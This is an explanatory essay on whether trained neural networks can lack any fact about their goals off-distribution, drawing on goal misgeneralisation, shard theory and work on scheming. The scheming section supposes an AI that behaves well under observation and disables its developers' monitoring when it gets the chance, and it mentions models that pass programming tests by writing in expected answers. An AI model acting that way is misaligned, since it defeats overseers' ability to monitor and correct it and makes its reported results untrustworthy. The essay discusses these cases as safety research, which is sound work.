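# Whether a trained network can lack any fact about its goals in untested situations

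## What would it mean for a network to have no fact about its goal?

AI safety researchers often ask what goal a trained neural network has, because they expect to learn from the answer how the network will behave in untested situations. This assumes that there is an answer. On some accounts of how networks learn, there may be none for certain new situations, because several goals would fit every fact about the network equally well. This is a stronger claim than that the network's goal is hard to discover, but people easily confuse the two.

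### Training by reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In a robot, the function might take a camera image as input and return a probability for each available movement. Training by reward (reinforcement learning) usually starts from weights that produce roughly random movement. The robot makes an attempt, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the movements that led to a high score become more probable. When the developers stop after many rounds, they have a policy, which is a function from each input to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy covers every image the camera could produce, including images of things that never appeared in training, because a function with fixed weights returns some output for any input.

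The training distribution consists of the situations that appeared in training and how often each one appeared. All other situations are off-distribution, and no scores from them affected the weights.

Suppose developers want a robot to fetch red balls. They train it in a room that holds red balls and grey boxes, and their program awards a point whenever the robot drops a red ball into a bin. Every ball in the room is red, and every red thing in it is a ball. The robot becomes good at this, steering around furniture and going after balls that roll away. Then someone carries it into another room that holds a red cube and a blue ball.

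Colour and shape were entangled proxies in the first room: they always came together, so no score could favour a robot that pursued one over a robot that pursued the other. A proxy, in the ordinary case, is something whose pursuit happens to serve a further end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives eating rich food as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has a tighter definition. There, a proxy goal is a reward function that leads to much the same optimal behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, and to radically different behaviour in some novel ones. The red cube and the blue ball are novel cases of exactly that sort. If only colour and shape matter, four goals fit the training room perfectly:

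| If the robot is after | fetching the red cube is | fetching the blue ball is |
|---|---|---|
| red things | a success | a mistake |
| balls | a mistake | a success |
| red balls only | a mistake | a mistake |
| anything red or ball-shaped | a success | a success |

The developers intended the third row, and their program would have awarded nothing for a cube. But nobody brought a cube in, so that part of the program had no effect on the weights.

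In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this tie and call it goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both make the same policies optimal under every distribution used in training. In their example, developers train a model to label code as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer who makes no errors on the training set. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's label are then equally good policies in training. The two policies give different labels to code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

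### What the robot does, what makes it do so, and what it is after

Suppose the robot rolls up to the red cube and carries it to the bin. It is an output fact that the robot would do this given those camera images. The weights determine this fact, and anyone with a copy of the network can discover it by running the network on the images.

There are also facts about which internal processes would produce the movement. For example, one group of units might respond to red patches and strongly influence the wheels, while another responds to curved edges and barely influences them. Or the network might predict the results of several movements and compare them. These facts can be very hard to extract from a large network, but they are ordinary facts about a physical system.

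Whether the robot succeeded or made a mistake depends on a goal fact, a fact about what it is aiming at. It succeeded if it is after red things, but if it is after balls, it made a mistake, like a person who bites into a wax apple. The robot's movement is the same in both cases, and the mechanism may be too, because a robot could find balls by detecting red.

Biology has real cases of this last kind. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, describe how blood clotting begins. Platelets, which have no receptor for injury itself, react to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call such a stand-in a marker, and they argue that markers make mistakes and mimicry possible because a marker can turn up without the thing it stands for. Finding a red detector in the robot doesn't settle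 whether redness is its marker for balls, in which case the cube fooled it, or the goal itself.

The answer depends on what counts as a mistake, which a physical description alone does not settle. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, in *Biological Mistakes*, observe that atoms and inorganic molecules never get anything wrong; they follow physical law. Following a rule is not enough either, because rules and goals define error differently. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* contrasts a goal with a rule that maps a stimulus to a response. Under the rule, an error is a failure to produce the specified response, whatever state of affairs results. Under the goal, an error is a failure to bring about the desired state, and detecting one can lead to corrective action. If the robot's rule is "grip when the image is mostly red", gripping the cube is correct under that rule, but this doesn't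 settle whether the cube was the right thing to bring back.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows why a complete list of a network's outputs is not enough to identify its goal. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. The policy maximises that function by construction. Such a function exists for the red-ball robot, for a broken robot and for a robot that spins in circles, and none of them can fail by its standard. A goal in the sense that matters here must be something the robot can fail at.

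The difference also has practical consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates two ways in which a policy can fail off-distribution. In capability misgeneralisation it acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralisation it competently advances a goal that nobody intended. A robot that took the cube for a ball needs better eyesight. Give better eyesight to a robot that is after red things, and it will bring back more cubes. The choice of remedy assumes that one of the two diagnoses is right. (A sceptic can answer that "would put the cube down if it saw better" is itself just another output fact. Whether goal facts amount to anything beyond large patterns of output facts is disputed, and a good deal of the argument over indeterminacy depends on it.)

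### The indeterminacy claim

Several candidate goals can call for the same actions throughout the training distribution but different actions in a new situation. The indeterminacy claim is that there can be a trained network for which no fact makes one of these goals the right account of what it is aiming at in the new situation. The relevant facts must include the network's outputs on every possible input, its internal workings, its training history, and any principle, such as a preference for simpler goals, that properly connects such facts to goals.

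The claim is that a network can lack any fact about its goal in an untested situation, so a single example would make it true without showing how common such networks are. The claim is also compatible with definite behaviour. The robot's weights may determine that it will fetch the cube, but if there is no fact about its goal in that situation, fetching the cube is neither a success nor a mistake.

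The tie in the training data establishes underdetermination, meaning that the evidence from training fits several goals, whether or not one of them is the right answer. It does not establish that there is no fact about the network's goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may output any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, then the method may output an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere. Their theorem leaves open which goal the agent ends up with, but gives no reason to think it might end up with no particular goal.

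The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the same distinction in his work on translation. He held that two manuals for translating a foreign language could differ and both be correct, since both could fit everything that the speakers say or are disposed to say. In his view, none of the meanings that the rival manuals assign to a sentence is the one it really has. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* stresses that his point was not about gaps in the evidence or the difficulty of finding out what foreign sentences mean. Quine's argument remains contested, and he himself came to call its boldest part a conjecture, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the argument. Calling the robot's goal underdetermined describes the evidence, while calling it indeterminate makes a claim about the robot, which requires a reason to think that nothing else settles which goal it has.

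### Four claims that resemble it

An indeterminate goal is most often confused with an unknown one. Suppose the robot is after balls but nobody has checked. An observer who knew every weight and output, and reasoned correctly, would know that the cube was a mistake. If the goal were indeterminate, the same observer would have nothing left to learn and still couldn't say whether the cube was a mistake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a shortage of evidence when they point out that we can usually guess an animal's drives and so infer its beliefs from its actions, whereas a language model's drives and beliefs are both uncertain. They touch on indeterminacy in a footnote about someone who has forgotten a keycard and says that it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard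 is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about which of them the person holds.

A strange goal can be as definite as an ordinary one, even though observers may find it baffling or have no word for it. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. One goal compatible with that training is to get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner and otherwise to avoid it. No sensible person would try to instil this goal, but it determines what counts as success in every maze. Similarly, the robot might be after red balls and, for no reason anyone can reconstruct, cubes whose sides are shorter than ten centimetres, in which case a nine-centimetre red cube would count as a success.

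Having several goals does not make a network indeterminate either. Kokotajlo distinguishes weighted compromises, in which a system constantly trades its goals off against each other, from if-else compromises, in which it pursues one goal in some contexts and another in the rest. He and two fellow forecasters each put the chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in an account of an advanced future system at 80 or 90 per cent. A robot with an if-else goal might pursue red things in bright rooms and balls in dim ones. Fetching a red cube would then be a mistake in a dim room but not in a bright one, so there is a fact about the robot's goal in each kind of room. A fact would be missing only if the robot entered a half-lit room and nothing about the robot determined which goal applied there.

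Finally, the robot might have no goals at all. A cruder machine might roll towards red patches and clamp on contact, without steering around a chair, and keep clamping at the air after the ball has rolled off. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how philosophers who take desires to be dispositions would test such a machine. They would check whether its whole set of dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The crude machine fails this test, so fetching a red ball is no more a success for it than fetching a cube, and talk of mistakes applies only to the people who built it. The robot in the example is different because it adjusts its movements until the ball is in the bin. If it dropped a grey box into the bin, that would be a mistake on all four rows of the table.

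### A gap in one place only

That last point shows how indeterminacy could be local. In the training room, the same outcomes count as success under every candidate goal, so the robot's goal there can be determinate in every respect that affects action. It may already be indeterminate in that room whether the robot is after the balls as balls or as red things, but no movement it could make there would be right on one reading and wrong on the other. The two readings differ about which action is right only once the robot encounters the cube.

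Quine made a similar claim about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he accepted that states of people's nervous systems make most statements about their beliefs true or false, but he thought that a few such statements are neither. His example was a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be hard to tell from lip service. In such a case, nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing the person would do under any test, determines whether they hold the belief. He didn't see this as a reason to stop talking about beliefs.

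Kokotajlo describes something similar in agents, whose goals may be "only stable & coherent in some normal range". He gives the example of a student who meets trolley problems for the first time and might have judged them differently after watching a different film the night before. He thinks some advanced AI systems may act on consistent goals in familiar situations and act unpredictably, though still competently, in very unfamiliar ones. Such instability makes indeterminacy more plausible but doesn't establish it, since a goal settled by accident can still be definite. If the robot fetches the cube from the left and ignores it from the right, and its responses to other odd objects are just as patchy, then no row of the table describes it much better than the others.

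Some would say that there can be no fact about a network's goal even in familiar situations. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants this cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or merely to have it, and whether it may only be looking for something yellow. They conclude that several equally valid descriptions of a goal can coexist, and that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Such fine distinctions arise for people too, as the keycard example shows, but they usually do no harm because the rival descriptions agree about every situation that anyone cares about. The cube is a harder case because the candidate goals call for opposite actions in a situation just beyond those covered in training. Shard theory gives a reason to expect no fact about the goal in such situations,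 since it traces learned motivation to many influences that were formed by past reinforcement and are triggered by particular contexts.

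## Why might a goal made of learned heuristics be undefined outside training?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward does not specify what a network wants, contrary to what many people suppose. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which the developers used to train the red-ball robot. In these methods, reward only determines how the training algorithm changes the weights, and the network itself need never represent it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen a link between a rubbish detector and a grabbing movement without the robot having to form any thought about reward.

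Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as a general description and replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. On either version, reward cannot separate proxies that always occur together, and Turner notes that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it.

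### How a shard forms

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope extended this account into shard theory, a theory of human values that its supporters also apply to artificial networks. A shard is an influence on decisions that was formed by past reinforcement and is triggered by context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar company.

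The best-known example is a baby who likes juice. When juice reaches the baby's tongue, the sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever made the baby grab the pouch and makes it more likely to recur when a pouch is within reach. Later the baby also learns to search for the pouch by moving around. By then its brain has a model of its surroundings, and the juice shard works through that model by making some plans more likely than others.

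Turner and Pope use "bidding" as a metaphor for a fairly mechanical process. When a baby's juice shard is active, it might bring back a memory of drinking juice, because such memories previously led the baby to plans that ended in juice. Most shards do no planning of their own, so if drawing attention to a pouch has never led to juice, there is no special reason to expect the juice shard to do it now.

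The baby has other shards too, for playing with toys or getting an adult's attention, each active in different circumstances. Shard theory predicts wavering, such as reaching for the bottle, turning to an interesting adult and then reaching for the bottle again, which would look irrational in a baby with a single goal.

### From many influences to a missing goal

Suppose training leaves the red-ball robot with two influences on its wheels, one that responds to red patches and one that responds to round outlines. In the training room they always favoured the same movement, so reward never adjusted the strength of one relative to the other. In front of the red cube, only the first is active. If the robot fetches the cube, the red influence was strong enough to move the wheels by itself, but that strength may be an accident of training on red balls, so the behaviour doesn't show that the robot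 was after red things.

A heuristic bundle is a system whose behaviour comes from many local rules, with no single represented goal behind them. Scott Alexander's "The Blue-Minimizing Robot" (2011) describes a very simple one, a robot that scans its surroundings and fires a laser at whatever looks blue to its camera. Its program contains a rule about pixels and nothing about how much blue there should be. An observer would naturally say that the robot is trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but if someone fits a lens that swaps colours, it fires at yellow things.

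Nora Belrose and Pope generalise this idea in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour, so that a system behaves as it does because of a goal inside it. They defend the opposite view, goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns a collection of context-activated heuristics, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. The AI may even attribute a goal to itself, but that attribution comes after the behaviour.

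Belrose and Pope's first argument concerns what they and others call a goal slot. A network with a goal slot has one part that stores a goal and another, the planner, that works out how to achieve whatever goal is stored, so changing the stored goal would immediately redirect the planner. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this arrangement because it is wasteful. Following the researcher Beren Millidge, they point out that a fully flexible planner must keep information that would matter only for goals the system doesn't have, and must forgo shortcuts that work only for its actual task. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. This last point is weak evidence about the network's internal structure, because evolution also selected whole organisms for how well they did,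 and organisms have many distinct parts.

In their second argument, they assume the network has an explicit inner objective but deny that this objective is its goal. They describe a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate some number of possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. An engineer could point to the part of this system that represents "low risk of a lawsuit", but the system's behavior depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose, and the classifier only influences the choice among them.

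If the system could search through vastly more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect the inner objective to take over and produce a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from records of past operations, where mentions of blackmail don't mark a plan as safe. They admit that a search process that arose in training is unlikely to be this simple, but they think it would have the same basic dynamics.

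The hospital planner shows that finding a represented objective is not enough to identify a system's goal. The planner even has something like a goal slot, since a hospital could replace its classifier with one that scores plans for cost. But the example leaves open whether the system as a whole has another goal or none. Belrose and Pope concede that reductionism doesn't answer every question about goals. Training data may illustrate contradictory patterns of goal-related behaviour, and they call it a major open question which of these patterns gain influence in different off-distribution situations.

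### The step from "no goal slot" to "no fact"

A network can have a goal without having a goal slot. A nuclear explosion consists of neutrons and splitting nuclei, none of which is itself the explosion, and no exact number of splittings marks where an explosion begins. Yet explosions happen, and people seldom doubt whether one has. A goal could likewise consist in the way many heuristics work together. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that a reductionist might identify goals directly with brain states, without reference to behaviour. So reductionism alone does not imply that goals are indeterminate.

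They do take the further step, writing that "there is no true underlying goal that an AI has". Drawing on the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they also say that goals with precise contents cannot exist in the physical world, in answer to an old puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Their reason is that real representations are always fuzzy, because they are abstractions that people derive from regularities in behaviour. But a fuzzy concept can still have clear cases. "Bald" is a fuzzy word, but a man with a full head of hair is definitely not bald. Similarly, the robot's goal could be fuzzy about lopsided balls and still make the cube a plain mistake. The cube is indeterminate only if it is a borderline case, and a general claim about fuzziness doesn't show that it is.

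Pope was more guarded in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. He doubted that there is any process for aligning a system to an arbitrary goal, or even "such a thing as a goal", but said he held the view only somewhat. He added that if goals do exist, they are almost exclusively artefacts of neural networks and similar learning systems. Artefacts can be real, so this is compatible with there being many facts about goals.

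In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce agents that care mainly about reward, and he describes what they might care about instead. His examples include agents that "intelligently optimize" for putting rubbish away and people who develop actual values, such as caring about dogs. He doesn't conclude that such goals are undefined outside training, so someone can accept his whole account of reward and still think that every trained network has a definite goal.

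The most direct reply to Belrose and Pope is that attributing a goal to a system can predict behaviour that no list of its past behaviours would. Suppose nobody has ever seen a particular chess program promote a pawn to a knight. Players almost always choose a queen, but in rare positions a knight is better. A list of the program's habits gives no reason to expect a knight in those positions, whereas the hypothesis that the program is trying to win predicts one. If the program does choose a knight, the hypothesis has identified something real about it, even if many local rules produced the move.

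This is a good reply to the view that goal-talk is just a convenient label, but it does less to settle conflicts between entangled proxies. Suppose every win in training came by checkmate. A program that aims to win and one that aims to checkmate would both promote to a knight when that is the quickest way to mate. They would behave differently only in a new kind of game, perhaps one where the opponent is about to lose on time and the program can either wait or press on with a risky attack. The successful prediction about the knight supports both hypotheses equally. It shows that the program has a goal roughly as specific as "winning at chess", but there may still be no fact about which of the two more specific goals it has.

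### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes these systems less drastically in his report *Scheming AIs*. He distinguishes clean goal-directedness, where cognition divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it, from messy goal-directedness, where the pursuit emerges from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires. He treats this as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a cookie from the jar without deciding to.

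Carlsmith expects some messiness even in very capable AIs, because local rules are fast. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts would work badly for trading cryptocurrency. But developers also want AIs that can handle unfamiliar tasks and obstacles, which explicit reasoning does better than brittle rules. How messy an AI is therefore depends partly on how varied its training was.

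A messy goal is still a goal, and Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise. But he observes that messiness makes it harder to draw lines between what a system ultimately wants, what it wants as a means, what it believes and what it can do. This gives the indeterminacy claim better support than the missing slot does. Anyone who asks whether the red-ball robot has poor eyesight or a different goal assumes that perceiving and wanting are separate in it. If one tangle of connections does the work of both, there may be nothing inside the robot that makes one diagnosis right and the other wrong. (Harder to draw is not the same as absent, of course.)

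Carlsmith also describes an agnostic who won't generalize beyond the training data. The agnostic grants that a model reliably gets high reward in training and may do competent things elsewhere, but won't predict that those things will point in similar enough directions to count as pursuing a goal, and says only "It's a policy". The agnostic is declining to guess, whereas the indeterminacy claim asserts something about the model. Carlsmith still takes the underlying worry seriously, and counts confusion about goal-directedness among his leading candidates for how thinking about alignment might be substantially misguided.

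### Whether shards have definite targets

One part of shard theory seems to count against indeterminacy. On Turner and Pope's account, most shards come to be about things in the agent's model of the world, rather than sensations or reward. A baby's juice shard is about juice, so a baby that crawls across the room for a pouch of coloured water has made a mistake, even before tasting it. If the robot had a shard that was about balls in the same way, fetching the cube would also be a mistake, and there would be a fact about its goal.

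This works only if the robot has a concept of balls that is distinct from its concept of red things. A robot that learned everything it knows in the training room had no use for the distinction, so it may have formed a single internal feature that responds to red balls. Calling that feature a concept of balls assumes what is in dispute. A robot that first watched many hours of video, with balls of every colour, could easily have two concepts. Turner thinks that training changes a network more easily in ways that build on concepts it already has, so on his view the difference would affect what the robot learned later. In his example, someone who already runs away from wolves is frightened by a bear and learns to run away from large furry animals.

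Even if the robot has two concepts, something has to connect one of them to its movements. Both are active whenever a red ball is in view, so reward can strengthen the influence of both. If only the concept of a ball guides the wheels, then under shard theory, the robot has a definite target. If both concepts guide them, the robot has two shards, and fetching the cube is a success for one and a failure for the other. That looks more like one of the compromises between several goals that Kokotajlo describes than like a missing goal, and a compromise can be definite.

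Shard theory therefore leads to indeterminacy less often than one might expect. There would be no fact about the goal if a shard's own concept didn't distinguish between the candidates, or if nothing settled how several shards combine into a goal of the whole robot. The theory has no specific account of how shards combine, including what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, and how a planner turns competing bids into an action.

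Critics also complained in 2022 that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given network. This is a serious gap for anyone using shards to show that goals are indeterminate. If one researcher can say the robot has a single red-ball shard, another can say it has a red shard and a ball shard, and nothing favors either description, then shards have the same indeterminacy they were supposed to explain.

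Shard theory may fit some systems better than others. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what is known about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make human values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who resolves to be honest in general has a standard for situations they have never met, and can recognise when they fail to meet it in one of those situations.

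One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay thought that its conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that its arguments were too confused to provide much evidence about either. This difference is plausible, because a language model learns from text by enormous numbers of people who wanted incompatible things. Its training therefore favors reproducing many patterns of goal-seeking but doesn't obviously rank them. Further training on long tasks could change this, since a system that keeps switching between patterns will finish few of them. It is unclear whether that pressure would combine the heuristics into a single goal.

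### Does a missing goal make scheming less likely?

Belrose and Pope developed goal reductionism to answer the counting argument for scheming, which Carlsmith set out in detail. A scheming AI behaves well in training because it calculates that this will help it gain power later for its own ends. According to the counting argument, a great many goals would lead a capable AI to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would lead it to earn high reward without scheming, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

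Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning fails elsewhere. They take a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Counting functions is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. A defender might say that goals are a special case, because training first settles on a goal and the behaviour follows from it. Goal reductionism removes this defence, since it denies that there is any goal for training to settle on first. (Other defenders count settings of the weights, which gives simpler functions a larger share, and reductionism does nothing against that version by itself.)

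This is a fair use of the view, but it gives much less support to the conclusion that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent. An AI might behave well while its developers were watching and disable their monitoring when it got the chance. Whether it would do so is an output fact, which the weights settle even if no goal fact explains it. A system that seized factories to make more red balls would do the same damage whether its goal was to make balls, to make red things, or nothing definite. Similarly, a hospital that followed the hospital planner's top-ranked plan would keep its operating room very clean but perform no operations, whatever the planner's goal is.

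Language models already provide milder examples. Some pass programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Turner (TurnTrout) argues that this doesn't refute his 2022 essay, because finding an unintended solution is different from seeking reward for its own sake. He may well be right about such a model's goal, but the program is useless either way.

Messiness could still make scheming less likely, for a reason unrelated to missing facts. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer needs cleaner goal-directedness than a model that simply does its job. It must behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its long-term goals, and be ready to stop when that calculation changes. He compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because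 Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed together like this, pretending will make it perform somewhat worse, and training may favour a model that doesn't need to pretend. Carlsmith offers this only as a consideration, because many humans seek power despite being messy.

The case against the counting argument doesn't depend on goal reductionism. In a memo that grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, Turner makes much the same objection without denying that AIs have goals. He says he has not shown scheming to be impossible, and he sets aside AIs that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. That exception is large now that developers routinely train their leading models to carry out long tasks on their own. Belrose and Pope, for their part, leave open which of a model's learned patterns would prevail off-distribution.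 This concession is just as important, because a model's first real opportunity to escape oversight would very likely be off-distribution.

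## What does training settle when two features always occur together?

A robot with two adjustable numbers is enough to show what reward settles and what it leaves open. Suppose this robot learns no movements, only a score for each item it sees, and fetches whichever item scores highest. Its score is

score = w₁ × redness + w₂ × roundness

A red ball has redness 1 and roundness 1, or (1, 1) for short, and a grey box is (0, 0). The developers want the score to match the reward, which is 1 for a red ball and 0 for a grey box.

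A grey box scores 0 whatever the weights are, so it has no effect on them. A red ball scores w₁ + w₂, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the training data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) responds only to redness and (0, 1) only to roundness, while (2, −1) lowers an item's score for being round. On a graph these pairs form a straight line, and every point on the line earns the same reward.

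### Where the weights end up

The developers measure the robot's error on a red ball as (1 − w₁ − w₂)², the square of the gap between reward and score. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Because redness and roundness are both 1, raising w₁ slightly helps exactly as much as raising w₂ by the same amount, so every step adds equal amounts to both. Weights that start at (a, b) therefore move in the direction (1, 1). Their difference stays at a − b, and they stop when their sum reaches 1, provided the steps are small enough. Only one pair has that sum and that difference:

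w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2

If both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5, and the red cube (1, 0) and the blue ball (0, 1) each score 0.5. If they start at (0.1, 0), they end at (0.55, 0.45), and the robot prefers the cube. The weight on redness was 0.1 higher before training, and training preserved that difference exactly.

Now suppose the camera software signals roundness twice as strongly, so that a red ball is (1, 2) and a blue ball is (0, 2). The rewards stay the same, but raising w₂ now helps twice as much as raising w₁, so each step adds twice as much to w₂ as to w₁. If both weights start at zero, they end at (0.2, 0.4). Starting the redness weight w₁ higher can still reverse the preference, but if w₂ starts at zero, w₁ has to start above 0.375.

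| Red ball | Starting weights | Final weights | Score of red cube | Score of blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All four robots score a red ball at 1 and a grey box at 0. A set of solutions fits the reward equally well, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the last row, the bias towards roundness comes entirely from the scale the camera software uses to report it. Chance plays a part because developers usually set the starting weights at random.

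The same reasoning holds for linear models with any number of features. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, each gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of them. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that if gradient descent converges, it reaches the perfect fit closest to where it started. For a robot that starts at (0, 0), that fit is (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the line.

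The trained robot thus has a definite score for the cube, the blue ball and any other item. A tie is definite too. If the robot fetched everything that scored above 0.4, the weights (0.5, 0.5) would make it bring back both new items, and if the threshold were 0.6, it would leave both behind. (Whether definite scores amount to a goal is another matter.)

This can matter even when the two features don't always occur together. Suppose red balls are (1, 1) again and the developers add some blue balls with a reward of 1. Only the weights (0, 1) now fit all the rewards. But with one blue ball for every thousand red ones, the weights first move quickly to the line where red balls are scored correctly, then move along it about 4,000 times more slowly. If the developers stop training once the robot scores red balls correctly, its starting weights will still largely determine what it does with a cube.

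### Where deep networks differ

A deep network passes its input through several layers, so the weights in one layer multiply the effects of those in another. This changes the outcome of training even if the network can compute the same scores as before. Let w₁ be the product of two adjustable numbers, and w₂ the product of two others. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the one it is multiplied by, so a larger weight grows faster.

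Suppose w₁ starts at 0.001 and w₂ at 0.002, and the red ball is (1, 1). The original robot would end at 0.4995 and 0.5005, which is nearly a tie. If the two factors of each weight start equal and the steps are small, the new robot preserves the ratio of the weights instead of their difference. It ends at one third and two thirds, so it scores the blue ball twice as high as the cube. If the red ball is (1, 2) and both weights start equal and extremely small, the roundness weight grows so much faster that the robot ends close to (0, 0.5) and almost ignores redness. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports that in networks of this kind, small starting weights generally favour the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to rely on few features, while large ones favour the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the weight over more features.

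Most real networks are also non-linear, and for them there may be no such neat description. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) cites a result by Vardi and Shamir that, for networks with just two layers of a common non-linear type, it might be impossible to express the bias as a preference for solutions that minimise any particular function. A deep network's earlier layers also learn during training how strongly to register roundness, rather than having someone set it. The linear robot is therefore a poor guide to which solution a large network will reach, but the large network will still reach one, as the robot does, with definite outputs everywhere.

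There is good evidence that real networks have strong biases. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to be almost perfect on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. The weights of these networks were often quite close to those of normally trained networks, which classified 98.5 per cent of new images correctly. Gradient descent could have ended at one of the bad solutions but consistently avoided them. However, the new images were of the same kind as the training images. A bias that reliably produces good answers on such images may still do little to determine which of two features a network uses when both occur together in nearly all of them.

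### Networks that match in training and differ elsewhere

Researchers can measure the role of chance by training the same network many times. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

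The copies performed almost equally well on new sentence pairs of the same kind, with accuracy ranging from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and any two agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object change places, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

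The outcome varied from run to run when subjects and objects were swapped, but hardly at all when the first sentence was in the passive. Given a sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers", every copy was wrong at least 96 per cent of the time about whether the senators had helped the managers. The training data and the copies' shared bias led all of them to the same mistake.

Later work on the same 100 copies found another difference from the linear robot, whose weights can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without causing any errors in training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that handled word order fairly well and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. A copy that settles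 in one basin during training may have no easy way to reach the other, so small early differences can have lasting effects.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere. They showed that the problem also arises outside neural networks, using a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 days and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days both give a rate of 0.1 a day, but by the standard equations about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak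 in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. The epidemic still has a true D, which more data would reveal.

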